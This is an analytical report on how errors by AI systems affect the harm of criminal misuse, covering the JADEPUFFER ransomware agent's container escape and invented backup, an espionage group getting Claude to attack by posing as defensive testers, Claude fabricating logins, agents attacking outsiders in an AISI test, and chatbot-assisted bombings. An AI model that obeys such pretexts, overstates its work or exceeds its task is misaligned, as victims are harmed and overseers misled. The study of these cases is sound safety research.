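The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example used throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. It is also a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin and passes on every deposit immediately. Clark offers two explanations. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever people send there by mistake. Or the attacker may control the wallet and have given the agent its address, which happens to match the example.

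The second reading is hard to believe. An address of this kind encodes a 160-bit number, so a new wallet would never match the famous example by chance, and the attacker would have to be whoever already owns it. A third possibility, which fits Walton's view of the operator, is that a person pasted in the example as a placeholder and forgot to change it. People often leave placeholders in documents, though Brandefense asserts that a human would not have made this error.

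If the wallet is a stranger's, a victim who paid would lose both the money and the data, and the attacker would earn nothing. The email address is more likely to be genuine. Clark at first wondered whether the model had invented it too, but the same address appeared in the next campaign.

Sources disagree about whether the attacker wanted money. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) says that mass destruction appears to have been the aim, whereas Sysdig's researchers told CyberScoop that JADEPUFFER is financially motivated. If destruction was the aim, the attack succeeded and should be classed with NotPetya. The best evidence that destruction was not the aim is the attacker's next piece of software.

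### A tool that keeps its keys

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker returned to the same Langflow server in July. This time the agent had a finished ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE. It encrypts its encryption key with the attacker's public key, as is standard, and a companion program generates the key pairs. If interrupted, ENCFORGE can restart without encrypting the same file twice and corrupting it. Somebody who only wanted to destroy data would need none of this, which suggests that the lost key in June was a mistake.

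The new program also attacks far more. The June attack hit one server's databases, but ENCFORGE searches a whole file system for about 180 types of file. Many of these belong to AI developers, including trained models, the data used to train them, and the indexes that let a model search documents. Clark estimates that rebuilding one commercial model costs between $75,000 and $500,000, and that the owner cannot even start if the training data was on the same machine. Offline backups would avoid most of that cost. (Sysdig sells protection for such systems, so it has some interest in a high figure.)

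Clark's title, which calls ENCFORGE "ransomware built to destroy AI models", is misleading because the program keeps its keys. But ENCFORGE is designed to make recovery without payment as hard as possible. It can delete the copies that Windows keeps for restoring files, and its ransom note threatens to delete the key after seven days.

It is unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything in July. The agent tried to download it and failed. The file name it requested returned an error when Sysdig tried it. Over the next five and a half minutes, the agent wrote and rewrote scripts to break out of its container, a closed-off environment, and run ENCFORGE on the machine underneath. Clark describes the result as a working escape. But the final script copies ENCFORGE from what seems to be the same folder where the agent had just failed to find it, and the report gives no count of encrypted files. If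 the machine was a decoy, it may have held nothing valuable. The July attack may therefore have been a harmless failure, despite the better software.

### Did competence make the attacks less harmful?

For a single file whose owner is willing to pay, ENCFORGE is less harmful than the June attack, because payment can at least buy the key. The total depends on how much more it reaches. Let V₁ be the value of the data that the faulty attack destroys and V₂ the value of the data that the working one encrypts, counting only what victims cannot restore from backups. A share q of victims pay, and p is again the share of the value that a decryptor restores. If the same victims pay the same ransom in both cases, the ransom cancels out, and the working attack does more harm on average when

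V₂(1 − qp) > V₁

If 48% of victims pay, as in Sophos's survey, and a decryptor restores 80% of the data's value, the working version does more harm than the botched one once it reaches data worth about 1.6 times as much. At the 23% payment rate that Coveware recorded in late 2025, the threshold is about 1.2 times. Because most victims don't pay, working keys reduce the average victim's loss by a limited amount, and a modest increase in reach can outweigh that reduction.

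A program that searches an entire file system could easily pass either threshold. It would not always do so, because the customer databases deleted in June might have been worth more to their owner than a few AI models.

In ENCFORGE, however, the attacker changed the targets as well as fixing the key, so it doesn't show what a competent version of the June attack would have done. That version would have encrypted the same 1,342 records, kept the key, and actually copied the databases before deleting them. This would have been better for a victim willing to pay, but perhaps worse for the victim's customers, because criminals would have held their personal data and could have sold or published it. If the agent invented the backup, the company lost its databases because of that error, but the error may also have kept its customers' details private.

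### Errors that cost the attacker time

Other agent errors have mainly inconvenienced the attackers. The best-known example comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

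Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report doesn't quantify the errors or estimate how many more organisations the group would have got into without them, so it is hard to judge how much protection the errors gave.

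These hallucinations did little damage partly because the next step tested them. When an attacker tries an invented password, the system rejects it and the attacker loses a few minutes. The spies also had no reason to delete anything, since they wanted to stay hidden. In June 2026 the agent deleted the originals, relying on a backup it had apparently invented, and no later step could undo the deletion.

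The espionage group also had people approve the steps where a mistake would matter most: the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and the final choice of data to take. This took little of their time; in one example from Anthropic, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. A similar review before the deletions would have given JADEPUFFER's operator a chance to look for the backup.

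A ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 combined human and AI work in a similar way. The attacker belonged to 3AM, a ransomware-for-hire operation. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reports that investigators at the security company Bitdefender found that parts of the intrusion looked like a person at a keyboard and other parts like an agent. One command to the schools' backup software used a connection and a login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of a command written from memory, as a model would write it.

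The timing also points to a model. On 13 September the attacker retried a failing command nine times, waiting between 40 and 101 seconds before each attempt, whether the change was a single word or a complete rewrite. A person would have needed longer for the rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a human chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out that somebody was copying text back and forth by hand.

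These errors did not prevent harm to the schools. Even at the slowest pace, nine retries would have taken about 15 minutes of an intrusion that lasted from 10 to 19 September. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attackers reached 50 machines, encrypted 37 of them and stole 40 files about the schools' finances.

### How far agents have improved

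The espionage campaign is more than a year old, and its errors are a poor guide to what agents do now. By May 2026, Sysdig had found an agent that moved from one vulnerable program to a company's cloud accounts and then to a database, whose contents it stole. Clark described the intrusion to Security magazine (Alger, 2026). Theft is simpler than extortion in one respect, since the thief doesn't have to restore any data or keep a decryption key.

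Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools to exploit software flaws.

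An agent can get much better at breaking into servers and still make false claims about whether it has saved a key, particularly if nothing in the attack depends on the key being saved. The two JADEPUFFER campaigns are weak evidence of progress on this problem, because the attacker solved it by giving the agent a finished program that handles the keys. Sysdig does not establish whether a person or a model wrote that program.

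Attackers' habits may matter more as models improve. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for orchestration, meaning how well they organise models and tools into a working operation, rather than for technical skill. If so, destructive failures are most likely among people who have a capable agent but don't check what it does. The school attackers seem to have supervised their agent closely, and they got both the files and the encryption they wanted.

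## Wrong instructions for physical attacks

When the JADEPUFFER agent's login failed, an error message showed it the mistake within seconds. Someone who follows wrong instructions for a bomb may discover the mistake only when the bomb fails during the attack or explodes in the workshop. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter with the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram told a Cambridge researcher, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But if the AI's answer is wrong, a fighter who trusts it is still relying on trial and error without knowing it.

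An attempt based on wrong instructions can end in four ways. It may do nothing, hurt the attacker, hurt bystanders or emergency workers, or release something that harms people the attacker didn't target. Very few documented cases involve AI, so most of the evidence comes from older attacks that people botched without it.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed germ attacks

The best-documented attacks that had no effect were by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the programme from interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. Bleek, who worked on it in its early stages, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

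The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and Narita airport. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 the cult released what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential area. No person is known to have been harmed. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets apparently died, though it is unclear whether the release killed them.

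*The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) reports that the Danzig team counted at least six attempted attacks. Bleek describes more separate releases, so the number depends on what counts as one attack, but all of them failed.

Bleek's most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. That error protected the cult as well as the public. Several members accidentally exposed themselves, and one reportedly slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but none of them became ill.

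A competent version of these attacks might have killed a great many people, so the errors prevented almost all of the harm. But the cult remained free to keep developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced its biological ones. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, where Japan's Ministry of Justice counts eight dead and about 140 injured. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. Police had taken samples after the neighbours' complaints in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

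In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that chemicals were easier because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. If he is right, false instructions should matter more in chemistry, because a novice trying to grow a pathogen would probably fail even with correct ones. Islamic State's record fits this pattern. According to Sørensen, the group carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never had a usable biological weapon, despite a combined budget for both of more than $10 million a year.

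### Bombs that go off early

Mistakes with explosives are more likely to hurt someone, often the bomb-maker. Reason collected news reports of such accidents, including one that killed eight militants in Pakistan's Khyber Agency. Borealis Threat and Risk describes an explosion that killed thirty Taliban at a bomb-making class in an Afghan mosque. StrategyPage (2005) linked accidents among Palestinian bomb-makers to inexperience. Israel had killed or imprisoned most of the skilled ones, and their replacements' bombs often went off too early or not at all.

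These reports don't show how often bomb-making ends in an accident. Reason notes that no official figures exist for terrorists killed by their own bombs, and even a complete list of deaths would not show how many bombs people built without an accident. Bombs that fail harmlessly rarely make the news. The reports may also undercount bystanders, since it is hard to check from a distance whether everyone killed in a house or a mosque was a militant.

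An early explosion usually does less harm than the planned attack would have, because people tend to build bombs away from the crowds they mean to hit. The exception is when more people are near the place where the bomb is built than near the target. If an attacker builds a bomb in his block of flats and plans to blow up an empty office at night, an accident at home could kill more people than the attack would have.

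A bomb that fails to explode can still be dangerous, because somebody has to make it safe without knowing what the builder got wrong. It also disrupts the lives of people nearby. In November 2026, Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* reported that a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" had led to the evacuation of 80 properties. The evacuation was a real harm, though much smaller than the harm a working bomb in the same building would have caused.

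The Matsumoto attack shows how badly bystanders can suffer when an attacker misses. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* explains that the cult was targeting three judges who were hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but eight bystanders died. A competent attack would probably have done even more harm, since gas that reached the judges would have reached their neighbours too.

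### Bombings that involved a chatbot

No publicly documented case shows a hallucination making a physical attack more harmful. Several attackers have used chatbots, but investigators have said much more about what the attackers asked than about whether the answers were right.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. According to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Seven people had minor injuries, and the hotel was almost undamaged. MPR News (2025) reported that the local sheriff said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped somebody build a particular device. Tom's Hardware described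 some of ChatGPT's answers as crucial to the planning.

Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025), in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound*, quote a federal explosives official who said the bomb was less sophisticated than one would expect from a man with Livelsberger's military experience. No official has blamed the chatbot for this. The sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned a more damaging attack, and said the damage was limited because the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the blast. But in notes that officials described afterwards, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call", and if he meant that, the attack largely succeeded.

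The Palm Springs bombing did far more damage. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look into ways of producing a powerful blast, according to chat records described in the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that, according to prosecutors, the chatbot helped him and an alleged accomplice devise recipes. In the one reply the newspaper quotes, the chatbot encourages an idea they had for improving the explosive. Neither the newspaper nor the prosecutors suggest that this advice was wrong.

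The chatbot's contribution is hard to isolate. Bartkus already had experience with explosives and had built rockets for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). The chat that the Justice Department describes took place in January, nearly four months before the attack. The two men then ran experiments in a garage, where they could have found and corrected a bad suggestion. Investigators could not conclusively establish what the explosive was made of, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025), so nobody can match it to the chatbot's advice. Bartkus's death is not evidence of a mistake, because he had planned a suicide bombing.

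Other cases are less informative. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding that an Al Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In the Indian state of Gujarat, police arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin. An investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*). His arrest ended the alleged plot, so the case doesn't count as botched misuse, whatever the quality of the advice. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

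### What Boko Haram's former members describe

The most detailed evidence on a terrorist group's use of chatbots suggests that they reduce accidents. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. The former members said they had used AI to build bombs that caused fewer casualties among their own fighters, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they also described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, although the study did not measure how much AI contributed.

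The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a contrasting case, in which a faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. The advice may have been wrong, but jumping a trench on a motorcycle is dangerous even with good advice. Either way, all the training deaths were on the attackers' side.

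Interviews like these probably understate the number of accidents. A bomb-maker who follows a hallucinated instruction and dies can't tell a researcher about it, and his comrades may never learn that the chatbot's error killed him. The former members may also exaggerate how useful AI was, or not know.

Tests of the models don't fill this gap. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. ASIS International reports that the models refused 57% of the time. If both figures come from the same test, about 11% of the replies were neither refusals nor usable. Some of those may have been vague, and others wrong in ways that could get somebody killed.

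### Pathogens that spread

The harm from explosives or poison is limited by how much the attacker has made. A pathogen that spreads from person to person has no such limit, so whether the attacker released it on purpose matters much less.

Suppose that each infected person infects two others on average. A deliberate release that infects 100 people is then only about seven rounds of infection ahead of an accident that infects one, because 2⁷ is 128. The accidental outbreak might die out by chance before it gets going. In the simplest model, the number of people each case infects varies randomly around the average R (a Poisson distribution), and the probability q that an outbreak from a single case dies out satisfies

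q = e^(−R(1 − q))

With R = 2, the chance q that an outbreak starting from one case dies out is about 20%. A deliberate release with 100 initial cases would almost certainly spread widely, and the accident would do so about 80% of the time. If the two outbreaks then reach the same size, the accident's expected harm is about 80% of the deliberate attack's. This is a simplification. With some diseases, a few people cause most of the infections, so an outbreak starting from one case is much more likely to die out. Health authorities might also contain either outbreak.

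The accident could even do more harm than the plan would have done if carried out competently. For example, a group might want a pathogen only as a threat and never intend to release it.

No terrorist group is known to have caused an accident of this kind. The closest precedent comes from a state weapons programme. In 1979 an accident released anthrax into the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, as Crime Library's *False Prophet* notes. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the deaths were largely among those exposed to the release itself. The same is true of botulinum toxin, so even a competent Aum Shinrikyo could not have started an epidemic with either of its weapons.

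A good reply to this worry is that anyone who can accidentally start an epidemic has already obtained a dangerous pathogen and kept it alive. Bleek considers obtaining the agent the greatest hurdle in bioterrorism, so wrong instructions would usually ruin the attempt long before there was anything to escape. Aum's accidents were harmless for this reason. In the 153-person laboratory trial described earlier, access to a model did not significantly help people complete the work. On this view, the danger comes from what the model gets right, and a test that gives credit for the early steps will detect it.

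The reply shows that such accidents should be rare, but they could still be severe. Bleek thinks that if Aum had grown a dangerous strain, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves while making and spreading it. An attacker with good advice on producing a pathogen and bad advice on containing it could cause the same kind of accident. Errors in the final stage of an attack also protect people less if the pathogen is contagious. A badly made sprayer might save a city from anthrax, but it would be little help against a contagious disease once the first few people had caught it. Even a very small probability of such an outbreak could therefore add a great deal to the expected harm.

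One error also does not make a set of instructions useless. The New York Times describes a scientist who asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He judged the 8,000-word answer not entirely accurate but still a significant help to somebody with bad intentions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chats the newspaper had collected lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Sørensen reports a similar view in Denmark's official 2026 biological threat assessment, which found that chatbots hallucinate, so someone who already knows the answer has to check their output. According to the assessment, trained scientists, who can do that checking, will probably gain much more from AI than novices.

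### Deliberately wrong answers as a safeguard

If errors usually protect the public, a developer might try to cause them on purpose. A model that detected a dangerous request could give a plausible but false answer instead of refusing.

The main argument for giving wrong instructions is that an attacker can recognise a refusal and then rephrase the question or try another model. Former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable, and some had training in how to get round them. Meyer (November 2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got help from four leading chatbots. A false answer doesn't alert the attacker, so he might waste months on it. He might also stop trusting chatbots, even when their answers are correct.

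Bleek reports that after Aum's germ attacks failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that they were. Even if they had been, the trick would have worked only for a while, since the cult went on to kill people with sarin.

A more immediate problem is that the developer can't control what the attacker does with a false answer. An error in a biological recipe will probably leave him with something harmless, but an error in instructions for an explosive could produce either a dud or a device that goes off while he is carrying it through a station. Experts could write false answers they knew were safe, but they would need one for every kind of request, and a model that makes up its own errors can't test them. Attackers might also catch a false answer by checking it against another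 AI tool. ASIS International notes that Boko Haram's operatives used several.

False answers would also put honest users at risk. Sørensen points out that a scientist's questions about handling a sample are often the same ones thousands of other people ask for legitimate reasons. An honest user who gets a refusal loses some time, but one who gets a false answer about a dangerous substance may act on it. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 requests, ten of them from people planning attacks, and false answers would stop three more of those attacks than refusals would. If one in 1,000 honest users got hurt by relying on a false answer, the policy would prevent those three attacks and injure about ten innocent people. That might be worth it if the attacks could start an epidemic, but probably not if most of them would have failed anyway. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published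 real ones.

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it designs its systems to refuse requests related to building weapons, and that it can close accounts and work with the police. Anthropic said its safeguards "are built to refuse dangerous requests", including those about explosives. Neither company mentioned giving false answers.

Anthropic sometimes directs users to a less capable model, but does so openly. When New York Times reporters asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, it refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, said this was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. But the older model described in detail the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage.

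## What capability tests and uplift studies count

Developers and governments test what a model can do by giving it, or people using it, a safe imitation of an attacker's task and scoring the result. The usual scores measure progress towards the attacker's goal, so a failed but destructive attempt can get anything from zero to nearly full marks, and the damage usually doesn't affect the score.

If an evaluator had run the JADEPUFFER attack of June 2026 in a simulated network, the agent would have scored zero on a test of extortion, as Sicarii's broken program would. It would have passed a test of taking control of a server, and deleting whole databases afterwards would not have lowered its score.

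### Repeated attempts

A model rarely does the same thing twice, so evaluators run each task several times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks and averages the results, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Other evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

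1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) show how quickly the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They criticise an earlier study that compared two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The method that scored 89% had 392 tries at each request, while the one that scored 31% had only one. In their own test, they sent each harmful request to an older model 50 times without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests worked at least once.

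The formula also leaves out what happens when attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of failing in a way that destroys something, and the attacker tries up to ten times but stops once he succeeds. He has a 65% chance of success and makes 6.5 attempts on average, of which 1.3 are destructive failures. A model with the same chance of success per attempt but only harmless failures would also get 65%.

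In a simulation, each attempt can start with a fresh copy of the target. A real attacker who wrecks a server may not get a second try, or may move on to another company and wreck something there.

### Steps through a simulated network

AISI's longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected database and divides the steps into nine milestones that earn partial credit.

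Models have improved quickly on this range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to AISI. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. In later tests it succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second range that imitates an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. NIST, the US standards agency, puts the average for the strongest American models at 28.5 steps.

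An agent that reached step 20 and then accidentally wiped the server it needed for step 21 would score 20, the same as an agent that reached step 20 and couldn't work out what to do next. AISI points out that its progress charts can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The charts also can't show whether it stalled because it had damaged a system it needed.

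The goal of the test also limits which failures it can detect. In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data, which doesn't require restoring anything, so it can't fail by losing a decryption key. It could even delete the database after copying it and still complete every step.

AISI's two posts on these results report steps, completed runs and the tokens used or money spent, but give no figures for data destroyed or machines left unusable. AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders and that agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response. In a separate case study, AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of one of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. Defenders who notice a clumsy agent may stop it before it breaks anything, so tests on a range without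 defenders could overstate both how often agents succeed and how often they do damage.

An agent can also cause trouble outside the simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

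Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so this was an accident rather than misuse. AISI found out when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then had to search the records of all the runs, using automated scans and expert reading, to find the other cases, which a count of completed steps would not have revealed.

### What a success costs the attacker

Irregular, which tests models on hacking challenges, argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a low success rate isn't very reassuring if attempts are cheap. It proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $1 on average and 1% of runs succeed, an attacker can expect to spend $100 per success. Irregular notes that this measure is largely missing from system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model,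 although the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 include some cost figures.

The table gives Irregular's results for one advanced model on two challenges. The last column follows from the success rates.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success | Failed runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting badly used encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | 58 |
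| Moving through a network and using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | 23 |

Failed runs matter to Irregular because the attacker has to pay for them. It considers criminals who try many targets and can tolerate failing at most of them, and it assumes that "failed cyberattacks can leave the target unchanged". They often do. When Claude invented passwords for the spies Anthropic caught in 2025, the targets' systems rejected the passwords. But if one failure in 20 did lasting damage, each success on the first challenge would come with about three targets damaged by failed attempts, and each success on the second with about one.

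Irregular recognises that an unsuccessful attack on a well-defended target may alert the defenders, close off the route or cause legal and political trouble. These are all setbacks for the attacker, and the calculation leaves out the victim's losses.

Cheaper models could make the omission more serious. AISI put the price of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, though DeepSeek gets less far on average. Using DeepSeek may or may not be the cheaper way to get one success, but it would produce many more failed attempts.

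### The Active Site trial

Biology studies more often test people, because someone has to do the laboratory work. The 153-participant trial mentioned earlier is the largest of these in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

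The participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

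The participants' five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got no instructions for these tasks. They had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

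Four people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result closest to a clear benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in that task was statistically significant.

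The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect on the core workflow. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

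People with models did get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the group with models. They write that "binary success/failure outcomes and task completion do not capture partial progress", and call this a critical limitation when few people finish.

Some of this progress didn't require doing a step correctly. In DNA assembly, for example, requesting materials counted as a step even if they were the wrong ones. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for this task. People using the models made their first requests sooner than the internet group but got the right materials at similar rates.

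Partial progress also matters for accidents, because someone who gets most of the way through a dangerous project and then fails may have something hazardous to spill, unlike someone who never starts. Three of the tasks had a milestone that everyone who succeeded must have passed, so we can work out from the published percentages how many people passed it but failed the task.

| Task | With models: passed milestone | Of these, fell short | Internet only: passed milestone | Of these, fell short |
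|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58 | 5 | 49 | 7 |
| DNA assembly | 22 | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| RNA measurement | 14 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

In DNA assembly, where the models made many mistakes, ten people with models and four without them got a usable partial result but never met the full standard. These numbers are too small to show that the models' mistakes caused the difference, and in cell culture slightly fewer people with models than without them had this outcome. But even a much larger trial would not show such a difference if it compared only final success rates.

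Hong and colleagues deliberately chose harmless materials and unconnected tasks, and all participants had safety training. Their paper doesn't report the number of spills, exposures or other safety incidents, either for each group or overall, so it can't show whether wrong advice from models caused more accidents or good advice prevented some. The second possibility is just as plausible for beginners working without a teacher.

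### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose summarising such studies with a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

U is about 0.79 for the core workflow in the Active Site trial. U is infinite if somebody succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attack possible.

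Harmful uplift means an increase in a user's ability to cause harm, but the ratio U usually compares how well people do a task with and without the model. People can cause harm by accident without much ability. Suppose five out of 100 people succeed in each group, so U = 1. If another 30 people fail destructively with the model, compared with ten without it, the model has added 20 destructive failures but U is still 1.

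The ratio could use damage as its measure of performance, since it works with anything a study can count. But damage is hard to measure with the tasks these studies use. As Vaccaro and colleagues explain, researchers can't ethically ask people to make weapons, so they use safe substitutes. A substitute that is safe enough for a beginner will usually produce little damage to count.

Studies done on computers are safer still, and the uplift they find can be much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study had 57 participants, ten of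 whom did most of the written problems and worked both with and without models.

This is consistent with the Active Site trial, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests may exaggerate how much models help beginners, who can't always recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in their trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to do something with your hands.

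A large gain in accuracy can also leave many errors. In a hypothetical case where the internet group answered 10% of the questions correctly, the group with models would have answered about 42% correctly and still gotten more than half wrong. Many of the questions ask people to pick every true statement from a list. A mistake that would ruin an experiment lowers the score as much as one that would expose the person doing it.

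### Errors in a written plan

Anthropic has tested whether its models help people plan a biological attack. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Groups in the 2025 trial had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

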